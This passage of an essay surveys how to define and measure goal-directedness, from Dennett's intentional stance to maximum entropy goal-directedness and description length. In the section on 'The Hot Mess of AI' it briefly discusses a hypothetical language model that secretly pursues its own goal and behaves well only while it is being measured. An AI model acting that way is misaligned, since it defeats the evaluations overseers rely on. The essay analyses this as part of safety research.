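An agent with limited abilities, however, can be uniquely optimal without being deterministic. The companion paper adapts a known puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. He wants to leave at the second exit. A driver who could count would do so every time, but this one has no memory and can't tell whether he has already passed an exit. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p is 1/2. The driver who in effect tosses a coin at each exit is therefore uniquely optimal among drivers with no memory.

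McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may help to separate good explanations from bad ones, but they say they have only begun to study these limits. They also say their framework lacks a crucial component, Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework identifies which goals and beliefs an observer can consistently ascribe but does not yet rank them. They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by ascribing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does.

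### Leaving it to the comparison

The definition of goal-directedness seems to avoid this problem, because it requires the goal explanation to be better than its rival. A commenter called Ronny made a similar reply to Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepted that every object maximises some utility function but thought the useful test was whether treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. Like Dennett, he thought this was true of chess programs, whose code takes too long to work through by hand. Ronny's other test was the length of a computer program that predicts the behaviour. A program for the twitching robot could print "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world and pick whatever movement best brings about the actual consequences of the twitching. The second would be longer and no more accurate, and Ronny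 compared it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

This handles the lectern and the robot without a list of permitted goals, but such a list may still be needed. Ronny assumed that the robot's goal concerns the consequences of its movements, so his second program has to model the world, which makes it long. If the goal can simply be to twitch, the program only has to choose the output "twitch", which takes a few more characters than printing it. Any rule can be turned into a goal in this way by adding "it wants to do what the rule prescribes", so the goal explanation never has to be more than those few characters longer. Ronny concedes that comparisons of program length depend on the programming language up to a fixed amount, so in a different language the goal explanation could be slightly shorter. The comparison works much better if goals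 of this sort are excluded.

Shah raised a different objection, that many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they need not worry that it will take over the world. One reply was that a definition of goal-directedness should include mice, which are not dangerous either, and that danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the system is. Another commenter liked the definition but doubted its practical use. Testing whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser would require working out its behaviour and comparing it with what various maximisers would do. Anyone who could do that could probably check directly whether the system would deceive people. This is a fair complaint about using the definition as a safety test, but it doesn't show that the definition picks out the wrong systems.

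### Simple goals

The most popular restriction is to allow only simple utility functions. Shah expected that an agent maximising a utility function written explicitly in its program would usually be goal-directed, since the function would have to be fairly simple. The restriction also answers Ngo's objection to Dennett that the intentional stance is useful only to a predictor who already knows which goals a system is likely to have. People know this about each other and about familiar machines, but not about a neural network with a trillion parameters. If goals have to be simple, the predictor has far fewer of them to consider.

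Requiring goals to be simple excludes irregular behaviour. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each second for 1,000 seconds to decide whether to twitch. Shah's function for that history has to record every toss, which takes about 1,000 bits, so it is as long as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. But the requirement doesn't exclude a robot that twitches once a second, because "twitch once a second" is a very short goal. The lectern's goal of staying put is simple too. Shah gave the example of an agent that picks actions beginning with the letter A, which is also a very simple goal, but one he did not want to count.

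The restriction also excludes things that should count as goals. Shah thought that something like human well-being should count, and nobody knows how to write that down briefly. A limit strict enough to exclude the letter A would also exclude human well-being, which would take far longer to describe. The obvious alternative is to treat simplicity as a matter of degree and give complicated goals a lower prior probability, which requires a measure of description length. Shah agreed that the theorems support conclusions about an agent's behaviour if one assumes that it cares about something and that the things it cares about are probably simple. But he thought that making this assumption already amounts to assuming that the agent is goal-directed.

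### Goals about the world

The letter A and the regular twitch are both short, and both concern the system's own outputs, whereas human well-being concerns the world. Shah contrasted these examples but said he didn't know how to state the difference in theoretical terms. Allowing only goals about the world would exclude "make exactly the moves that this machine makes" and would justify Ronny's assumption that a goal explanation has to model consequences.

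But outputs are also part of the world. When the robot twitches, its arm displaces some air, and "the air moves in exactly this pattern" is formally a goal about the world. Ronny's version of Shah's function assigns 1 to all the actual consequences of an object's behaviour, so it satisfies the restriction, and only its complexity counts against it. Limiting goals to the final state of the world, rather than its history, only partly solves this, because a sufficiently detailed state contains traces of how it came about. The restriction is also too strict in some cases. A singer who wants to hold a note has a goal about her own output, and so does a person who refuses to lie whatever the consequences.

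*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a paper on testing whether language models act on the beliefs they report, imposes a more precise limit. Its utility function u(a, θ) may depend on the action a and the unknown state of the world θ, but not on the evidence x the agent has received. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the value of carrying it may depend on whether it rains, but not on the forecast. The forecast can affect the decision only by changing the person's belief about rain, so two forecasts that produce the same belief must make carrying the umbrella equally likely. Without this limit, a utility function could assign 1 to whatever the person does after each forecast, and the observer could explain every choice without ascribing any belief about rain.

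The paper also requires that, for at least one pair of actions, the expected advantage of one over the other change with the evidence. This rules out the constant utility function and one that simply rewards twitching. It still allows goals about one's own actions, which makes it more attractive than banning such goals outright. The requirement works because the beliefs come from an independent source, here the language model's own answers. If an observer could also choose the beliefs, she could take the unknown state to be the forecast itself, and the requirement would no longer exclude anything.

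This difficulty affects every restriction that applies to goals alone. The environment that McGregor and colleagues build for their proof works whatever counts as success. Suppose success means that a room the system cannot sense reaches 20 degrees. The twitching robot then perfectly pursues a simple goal about the world, provided it believes that the room will reach 20 degrees only if it twitches on schedule. Excluding this case requires limiting beliefs too. Dennett's procedure does so by starting from the truths that the system's experience has made available, and a robot's experience would hardly teach it that twitching heats rooms. A definition that takes its goals from the intentional stance therefore also needs Dennett's rule about beliefs.

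### Goals in the system's own concepts

Ngo proposed giving up utility functions over states of the world and defining an agent's goals in terms of whatever concepts it has. Those concepts may refer to outcomes, moral rules or the agent's own thoughts. Under this definition, the person who refuses to lie can have the goal of not lying, because she has the concept of a lie. The lectern has no concepts, so it has no goals. The robot could have the goal of twitching only if something in it represented twitching, and a motor on a timer contains no such representation.

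The proposal excludes the right cases, and it can also separate goals that a utility function treats as the same. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone may believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both are true in the same states of the world. Their framework cannot express this difference, and neither can any function that assigns numbers to states. Yet the difference could affect behaviour. A child told to leave seven biscuits in the jar can obey at once, but if told to make the square of their number 49, the child may need some time and may get it wrong.

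In a discussion of the proposal, a reader suggested that goals in Ngo's sense might be utility functions after all, defined over groups of states, where the agent's concepts don't distinguish between states in the same group. Ngo liked the idea of grouping states but wasn't confident that it would fit every set of concepts. He expected the goals of advanced systems to resemble high-level human thought more than low-level human thought, and said he was still confused about the matter.

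There is some evidence that goals built from concepts are useful in practice. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expressed goals in a planning language that describes a situation through objects and the relations between them. Their method inferred goals from behaviour better than a standard method that infers numerical rewards, and its inferences resembled people's inferences from the same behaviour. But the researchers supplied the concepts. For an unfamiliar system, somebody would have to discover which concepts it has, and there is no agreed account of what a concept in a neural network is. Discovering them would presumably mean examining the system's internal structure, which gives up the advantage of working from behaviour alone. Of the restrictions proposed so far, this one seems to best identify what may count as a goal, but it also seems the hardest to apply.

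### Two views of an agent

What may count as a goal was still an open question in September 2026, when Levine published his survey. He regards Dennett's intentional stance as an increasingly useful way to describe and predict AI agents, and he thinks people who object to speaking of a machine's goals deserve a proper answer. A mathematical answer would define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure whether a system has them. No such definitions exist yet, so he turns to two research traditions that could contribute to them.

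In economics and game theory, an agent is a utility maximiser. It has a model of how the world works, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Its utility function assigns a value to each complete course of events, including the agent's own actions. Levine's main reservation is that exact updating and planning would require unlimited computation.

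In the other tradition, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, an agent is an active predictor. It also has a model of the world, but it only approximates Bayes' rule, as well as it can within some manageable family of beliefs. Its goal is a probability distribution g over observations, which gives high probability to the observations it "wants". The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), and the agent chooses a policy that keeps expected surprise low, with a bonus for observations that are likely to be informative. Levine's example is a creature whose g puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C, so it finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

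Suppose, to simplify, that g gives "warm" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the surprise is about 0.11 for warm and 2.30 for cold. If the creature expects to be warm with probability 0.8 in a coat and 0.5 without one, its expected surprise is about 0.54 with the coat and 1.20 without. Adding up log g(x) over time gives a utility function, so the same action is best on both views, apart from the effect of the bonus for information.

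Neither view settles what may count as a goal. Shah's function for the twitching robot is a valid utility function over courses of events. The second view limits goals to what the agent observes, but if the robot has sensors in its joints, g can still favour the sensation of twitching. Goals about observations also fail to distinguish a warm room from a warm thermometer. As Levine notes, any bounded utility function on observations can be written as a distribution like g, so the change of notation excludes none of these functions.

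Levine reports a proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that if an agent's utility function is known and the agent performs well enough under a wide range of changes to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, each of which works only on its own variant of a disease. Experimenters vary the probability α of the first variant to find where the agent switches treatments. If it switches at α = 0.4, it must regard the first treatment as 1.5 times as effective as the second, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. The calculation depends on knowing that the agent wants to cure the patient. Levine writes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour, because many pairs of goal and model produce the same behaviour.

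## Measuring accuracy and deciding how much error to tolerate

Once an observer has attributed a goal and some beliefs to a system, she can work out what it ought to do and compare this with what it does. The two will rarely match exactly. A chess computer might miss a good move, or a thermostat might switch a minute late, and she has to decide how much this counts against her explanation. To decide, she needs a way to score accuracy and an assumption about how often and in what way a system with that goal would go wrong.

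### Three ways to score a prediction

The most obvious score is the distance between predicted and observed behaviour. An alignment researcher who tried to make "better explained" precise gave an example in which the choice of distance measure matters a great deal. It compares two predictions of a path, one that is correct except that it is always a step behind, and one that is exactly right half the time but occasionally far off.

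Suppose a robot moves one square along a corridor each minute for ten minutes, and an observer has two sets of predictions of its position. The first set is off by one square every time. The second is exactly right five times, off by one square four times and off by twenty squares once. The second set has more exact hits (five against none), but the first has a smaller average error (1 square against 2.4). Neither measure is mistaken, and the ranking of two goals could likewise depend on which measure the observer uses.

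Many goals also allow several equally good courses of action. A robot that has to get two squares east and two squares north can take any of six shortest routes. If the observer compares the robot's path with the nearest of the six, any of these routes counts as a perfect match. If she averages the distance from its path to all six, even a robot that takes one of them gets an imperfect score, because the goal does not determine which one it takes.

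Another approach is to calculate how much reward the observed behaviour would earn if the system had the proposed goal, and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. This penalises a system that takes a poor route, such as a wasp that flies into a sugar trap and dies there, less than a distance measure does. A goal that gives every behaviour the maximum score would explain everything perfectly, so one proposal is to require each goal to give at least one behaviour a score of 0. This rules out the constant utility function but still allows goals that are very easy to achieve. For example, a robot wandering at random through a hundred squares will score about 0.99 for the goal of staying out of one particular square.

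The remaining approach is to have the explanation assign a probability to every possible behaviour, then check the probability it gave to the behaviour that occurred. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, an explanation that allows many behaviours has to give each a lower probability. The goal with six shortest routes, for example, gives each route a probability of only 1/6.

If the system behaves randomly, the observer has to combine the actual frequency of each behaviour with its predicted probability. The researcher's formula multiplies the two for each behaviour and adds the results, which rewards overconfidence. Suppose a mouse runs towards cheese nine times in ten. A prediction that it always will scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, while the correct prediction scores only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Statisticians usually avoid this by averaging the logarithm of the predicted probability.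 The correct prediction then gets the best possible score, and the overconfident one falls to minus infinity the first time the mouse doesn't run towards the cheese.

### Explanatory power

An explanation can be accurate about everything it covers and still cover very little, so the same researcher wanted to judge explanations by their power as well as their accuracy. For a charged particle in a box with a vertical magnetic field, gravity predicts the vertical motion but almost nothing about the sideways motion. Similarly, "it wants to win" may predict the result of a strong chess computer's game with near certainty and still leave half a dozen candidate moves open at each turn.

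For the particle in the box, scoring explanations by probability measures this kind of power better than counting how many independent aspects of the behaviour they predict. The count can't distinguish predicting the particle's full path from predicting only its height over time, because both have infinitely many dimensions. A probability score can distinguish them, because an explanation that leaves something open has to spread its probability over all the possibilities.

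Explanations can also be weak because they hold only under certain conditions, as Newtonian gravity does. The researcher proposed averaging accuracy over the relevant conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. If a goal predicts 90% of a thermostat's switching in cold weather and 50% in warm weather, and the weather is cold for 40% of the year, the goal's score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. The same goal would score 0.86 for the same thermostat in a place that is cold for 90% of the year. The observer also has to know in advance which conditions matter, but people often discover these only when an explanation fails.

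### Allowing for mistakes

An explanation that assumes perfect rationality gives zero probability to any action that the agent expects to serve its goal less well than another. If a chess program plays forty sensible moves and then gives away its queen for nothing, the last move refutes the hypothesis that the program is perfectly rational and wants to win, even though the hypothesis correctly predicted the first forty. The observer can allow for mistakes by building an error model into the explanation from the start, instead of ascribing some strange belief to the program to keep the hypothesis.

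The simplest error model gives the agent a fixed chance of going wrong. With probability ε it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the best one. AI researchers call this an ε-greedy policy. The other common model makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones, using what is known as the Boltzmann formula:

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′)).

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, the sum is over all available actions, and β represents how rational the agent is. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain, and if β is negative, the agent favours bad actions over good ones.

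The two models can assign very different probabilities to the same move. Suppose a player has three moves, worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the last one loses the queen. With β at 10, the Boltzmann formula gives them probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003. An ε-greedy player with ε at 0.2 chooses the best move with probability 0.87 and each of the others with probability 0.07. The chance of losing the queen is therefore about 1 in 30,000 under the Boltzmann model and 1 in 15 under the ε-greedy model, while the slightly inferior move is four times as likely under the Boltzmann model.

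The right error model depends on why the system makes mistakes. A chess player who misjudges positions will confuse moves of nearly equal value much more often than he will give up his queen by mistake, so the Boltzmann formula suits him. A loose wire or a bug in a program can produce a disastrous action as easily as a harmless one, so a fixed chance of error is more realistic for these faults. An observer who uses the wrong model may reject a goal that the system has.

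She can also make an explanation immune to evidence by allowing too much error. With ε at 1 or β at 0, the agent acts entirely at random, so its goal makes no difference to the prediction and any behaviour is compatible with the explanation. A sensible measure should therefore fit the level of competence to the system, but count only how much the goal improves the prediction over chance.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

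In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a measure of this kind, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), from Dennett's intentional stance. They define a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that it can be predicted well by assuming that it optimises that function.

To apply the definition, an observer first draws a causal model of the situation. In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid with cheese on its left or its right, each with probability 1/2. The mouse can see where the cheese is and moves left or right. The model has one variable each for the cheese's position, the mouse's move and the result. The observer then proposes that the move is a decision and that the mouse's utility depends on the result, for instance +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

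Next she needs to know how a mouse with that utility function would behave at each level of competence. For every level of expected utility that the mouse could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name. Choosing the most random policy means assuming nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. The observer then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the real one, and compares its predictions with those of a policy that chooses uniformly at random:

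MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

In this formula, π is the system's actual policy, and π* ranges over the most random policies for utility function U. D is a decision, Pa_D is what the system can observe when it makes that decision, and |D| is the number of actions available to it. E_π is the expectation when the system follows π.

For problems in which each state depends only on the previous state and action, MacDermott and colleagues prove that there is exactly one most random policy for each level of expected utility. It follows the Boltzmann formula, with an action's value including what the agent can expect to gain later. Finding the best π* then only requires adjusting β. A fixed β would make the predictions depend on the scale of the utilities. If the observer set β at 1, she would expect the mouse to run towards the cheese with probability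 0.88. Writing the same preferences as +2 and −2 would raise the probability to 0.98, although the mouse's wants would not have changed. When β is free to vary, it halves as the utilities double, so the score stays the same.

For a mouse that goes the right way nine times in ten, the best-fitting β is log 3, or about 1.1, which makes π* go towards the cheese with probability 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

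0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ ½ ≈ −0.137 − 0.332 + 1 = 0.531 bits.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses by coin toss scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for a mouse that succeeds with probability 0.8. They use natural logarithms and get 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, which is equivalent to 0.28 bits out of 1. The score falls quickly with error, since a mouse that errs one time in ten loses almost half of the maximum score.

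A mouse that always runs to the right is perfectly predictable and gets the cheese half the time, but it scores 0 because assuming it wants the cheese predicts its moves no better than chance. The measure thus depends on how well a given goal predicts behavior, not on how predictable the behavior is overall. Because β can be negative, the measure doesn't distinguish seeking from avoiding, so a mouse that gets the cheese only one time in ten also scores 0.53 bits for the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

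The score ranges from 0 to the sum of log |D| over all the decisions. It reaches the maximum if the system follows a policy that is uniquely best or uniquely worst for the goal. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and the number of options for each. A thermostat that makes ten on-or-off decisions could score up to 10 bits, and a chess player who makes forty moves with thirty options each could score up to about 196. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer task gives more opportunities to collect that evidence. A higher score on a longer task therefore doesn't mean that the system is more goal-directed in any ordinary sense.

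Comparing a goal with pure chance is also a much weaker test than comparing it with a mechanism. A working thermostat gets the maximum score for wanting a steady temperature, although a rule about when its switch opens and closes predicts its behaviour equally well. MEG measures how accurately a goal predicts behaviour, which is only part of what the definition of goal-directedness requires.

When the observer doesn't know the goal, she can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. But if the class is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, including the policy of the robot that just twitches. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness towards other variables, such as the states the system reaches. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards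 the text it produces.

### A grid with a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

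One experiment tested ε-greedy policies with ε rising from 0.1 to 0.9. The score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.2 at ε = 0.5, and to almost nothing after that. A small neural network was also used to search for the utility function over states that gave the highest score. That score fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1. As the policies became more random, no goal predicted them well.

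In the other experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, but the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the general fall to more policies doing well when the goal region is larger. If a goal is easy to reach, reaching it is weak evidence that the agent was trying to. Adding up the reward would not show this difference.

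The two experiments together show how sensitive the measure is to the error model. An observer who knew the true goal but was wrong about how the agent errs would have found almost no sign of that goal. The best policy for the one-square goal scored 37.8, while a policy that acted at random only a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for what appears to be the same reward. This is probably because these agents make mistakes at a fixed rate, even beside the cliff, whereas the Boltzmann formula treats mistakes that lose a lot of reward as nearly impossible unless β is low. A low β then predicts careless behaviour everywhere else too. The network's score fell far less, from 34.3 to 26.1, presumably because it could find a utility function under which those mistakes lost less utility.

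### The empty maze, the stone and the black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections use variations on the mouse example. In one, the maze contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good for getting cheese, so they argue that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it, and that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

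MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. If all policies earn the same expected utility, the most random policy that earns it is the uniform one, which predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest score available in an empty maze, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but it is not much of a problem if the score measures evidence, because it only means that nothing a mouse does in an empty maze can show whether it wants cheese.

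A more serious difficulty with the same example is that MEG does not account for false beliefs. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty maze seems to want cheese as much as any mouse. Dennett would explain its behaviour by its false belief that the maze contains cheese, but MEG calculates expected utility in the real environment, which has no cheese. An observer could use the environment the mouse believes in instead, but she would then have to ascribe beliefs as well as a goal.

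Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, and concede that the proof may already handle this case. It does so only if the observer lists just the actions the stone can really take. Staying put is the only one, so the stone's maximum score is log 1, which is 0. If the observer mistakenly lists moving left and moving right as well, the stone scores about 0.58 bits for avoiding the cheese, because staying put never gets it. The observer therefore has to know what a system can do before she can use its behaviour as evidence of its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a later method by Everitt and colleagues that measures an agent's capabilities separately and then measures how fully the agent uses them.

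In the last variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how one formalises the case. If utility depends only on ending up in the hole, every policy has the same utility and the score is 0, by the same proof as before. If utility also depends on how soon the mouse arrives, and one route is quicker, a mouse that takes the quicker route can score above 0. I don't think this is a defect of the formula, because falling in as soon as possible is a different goal from falling in.

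Rajcic and Søgaard's hardest objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now rather than later. In general, an observer has to distinguish a goal made up of several conditions from one that adds a further condition, for example winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. They consider this far from trivial unless someone has already defined the goals precisely.

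When two such goals predict different behaviour, MEG can rank them, but the CliffWorld results suggest that it tends to score the narrower one higher. With four goal squares, the best policy scored 18.9 for its true reward and 35.4 for a utility function that the network found. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its path better. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through certain intermediate steps, it scores at least as high for those steps as for the outcome. A mouse that wants to eat the cheese will therefore score at least as high for reaching it as for eating it. When two goals predict exactly the same behaviour, no accuracy score can separate them, and the observer has to try other situations, such as replacing the cheese with some other food.

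Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure like this shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They say the score depends heavily on the choice of variables and measures the evidence those variables provide, so a low score may mean only that the observer chose the wrong ones. But once the observer has fixed the variables, the available actions and the environment, the policy determines the score, and everyone who calculates it gets the same result.

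### Systematic and random errors in language models

An error model also assumes that the errors are more or less random. If a system keeps going wrong in the same direction, it may be pursuing some other goal competently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated which kind of error language models make. They asked a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

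error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

Suppose the cheese is on the left, and score the mouse 1 for going left and 0 for going right. If it goes left nine times in ten, its average score is 0.9, so its bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its error-incoherence is 0.09/(0.01 + 0.09), or 90%. A mouse that goes left only one time in ten has the same variance but a bias² of 0.81, so its error-incoherence is 10%. The mouse that usually reaches the cheese therefore has the higher error-incoherence, even though wanting the cheese explains its behaviour very well.

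Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found that the longer ones were more incoherent but about equally accurate. One critic suggested this may be due more to the questions than to the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible.

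Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimisation procedure step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged.

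Random errors give an observer no reason to ascribe a different goal, because no other goal would predict them. If the system succeeds often enough, she can keep ascribing the intended goal and lower her estimate of its competence. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence in this sense covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes. If so, an error model with a single parameter, such as ε or β, may fit none of them well.

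Systematic errors are a reason to look for another goal, but they don't show that there is one. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times may have learned a false fact. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical essay by RobertM, argues similarly that the small models in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they lacked the ability to do better. To support the claim that a model has another goal, the errors would have to favour the same outcome across many different questions, and a measure that looks at the answers to each question separately cannot detect this. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks for which they thought training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to make up most of the error as models become more capable.

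RobertM's main complaint was that a proportion doesn't measure the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely "incoherent" even though it is almost never wrong, and he saw no reason to be reassured about what such a model might pursue. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that he would still find such a model much less worrying, because he would expect any aim it pursued outside its training to change from one occasion to the next. He argued that if a model secretly and consistently worked towards its own ends, this would show up as bias. RobertM had objected that such a model could behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it, so neither its bias nor its variance would reveal the goal.

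Some random behaviour isn't error. A commenter on RobertM's essay pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player could look incoherent. MEG has this problem too. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose each move with probability 1/3, but a player who does this gets a MEG score of 0 for the goal of winning.

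## Measuring simplicity and trading it against error

MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, but it does not count the length of the goal. An observer could therefore ascribe a thousand separate desires to a system, one for each thing it has done, without penalty. To penalise such an explanation, she needs to measure its length and its errors in the same unit. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used the bit, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options.

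### The bar code

Dennett printed six pictures, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. All six started from a pattern he called bar code, in which every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, to form five black bars. He then used a computer to add different amounts of random noise. In frame D the bars are almost perfect. Frames A and C have 25% noise, and frame F has so much that nobody could tell it from random dots.

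A frame can be sent by reporting the colour of every dot in turn. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits and works for any picture. A much shorter message can convey frame D by describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit. Dennett therefore says that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description. He drew on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if nothing much shorter than the series itself can reproduce it.

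Giving a frame a short name doesn't remove the need to define it. "F" is a short message, but the receiver could be sent any of 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and naming them all requires names of up to 900 bits. Likewise, if an observer invents a word for exactly what a robot did and calls that the robot's goal, her explanation is short only because it leaves out the word's definition.

Dennett doesn't calculate how long the lists of exceptions would be. Numbering the wrong dots, as he does for frame D, is wasteful. A number between 1 and 900 takes about 10 bits, so ninety exceptions would take as many bits as the whole bit map. A better code makes use of the fact that the order of the exceptions doesn't matter. If a proportion p of n dots is wrong, and the errors follow no pattern, the best code needs on average about

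n × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The description of the bars needs some bits as well. If it takes 50, the totals for 900 dots are as follows.

| Wrong dots | Bits for the errors | Total | Saving on the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 | 777 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 | 428 |
| 25% | 730 | 780 | 120 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 | −50 |

Correcting errors can add a lot to the length of a description. When the bar code gets a quarter of the dots wrong, correcting them takes 81% of the length of the bit map. When it gets half of them wrong, describing the bars saves nothing, which is why Dennett says that describing frame F in this way would tend to take slightly longer than the bit map. Ordinary file compression shows the same trend. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces six increasingly noisy images from the philosopher Tyler Millhouse. Each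 is 65 KB uncompressed, and they compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

### How many errors are too many

An observer can decide how many errors to tolerate in an explanation by adding the bits needed to state the explanation to the bits needed to correct its errors. The observer then prefers the explanation with the smallest total, which is called its two-part description length.

The acceptable error rate rises with the amount of data, because the observer states the explanation only once. For a single row of 90 dots, the 50-bit bar code beats the bit map as long as fewer than about 9% of the dots are wrong. The limit is about 36% for 900 dots and about 46% for 9,000.

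The same calculation applies to the chess program that plays forty sensible moves and then gives away its queen. With thirty legal moves at each turn, listing all 41 moves takes about 201 bits. Suppose the assumption that the program wants to win narrows each choice to six moves. Picking one of six takes about 2.6 bits, so the forty sensible moves take about 103 bits. For the blunder, the observer needs about 7 bits to mark where the explanation failed and about 5 to specify which of the other 24 moves the program made. The total is about 115 bits, which is only about 9 more than if the last move had been sensible too, so one blunder does little damage to the explanation.

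The length of the explanation itself is a bigger problem. The explanation saves 86 bits on this game, but the rules of chess surely take more than that to write down, so an observer who had to include them would do better to list the moves. Over a hundred similar games, however, the explanation would save about 8,600 bits, and she would have to state the rules only once.

The error model determines how many bits each mistake adds, because recording an event takes −log₂ p bits if the explanation gives it probability p. The observer can also express simplicity as a probability, by giving an explanation of L bits a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L). The explanation with the smallest total number of bits is then also the most probable one after she has seen the behaviour.

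### What the total assumes

Dennett didn't insist on the smallest total. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates a lot of noise. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and expects only 5% errors. Brown claims that his pattern is more real. Jones answers that Brown has to work hard for every prediction, while Jones gets just as rich with a sloppier system because he can make more bets. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one of them right and the other wrong.

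We can choose between them by taking the lower two-part total. If Jones is wrong about 25% of 900 dots, specifying his errors takes 730 bits, while specifying Brown's takes 258. Brown's total is therefore lower as long as his explanation is less than 472 bits longer than Jones's. This comparison assumes that a bit of explanation counts the same as a bit of error, and that Brown's extra work doesn't count.

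It also assumes that all errors of the same probability matter equally. If an explanation gets one action in a thousand wrong, marking the exception takes about 11 bits, whether the action loses a pawn or cuts off a city's electricity. Dennett says the choice of explanation depends partly on how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort the predictor can spare. In an example he takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are. Someone responsible for a powerful AI system may care a great deal about rare failures.

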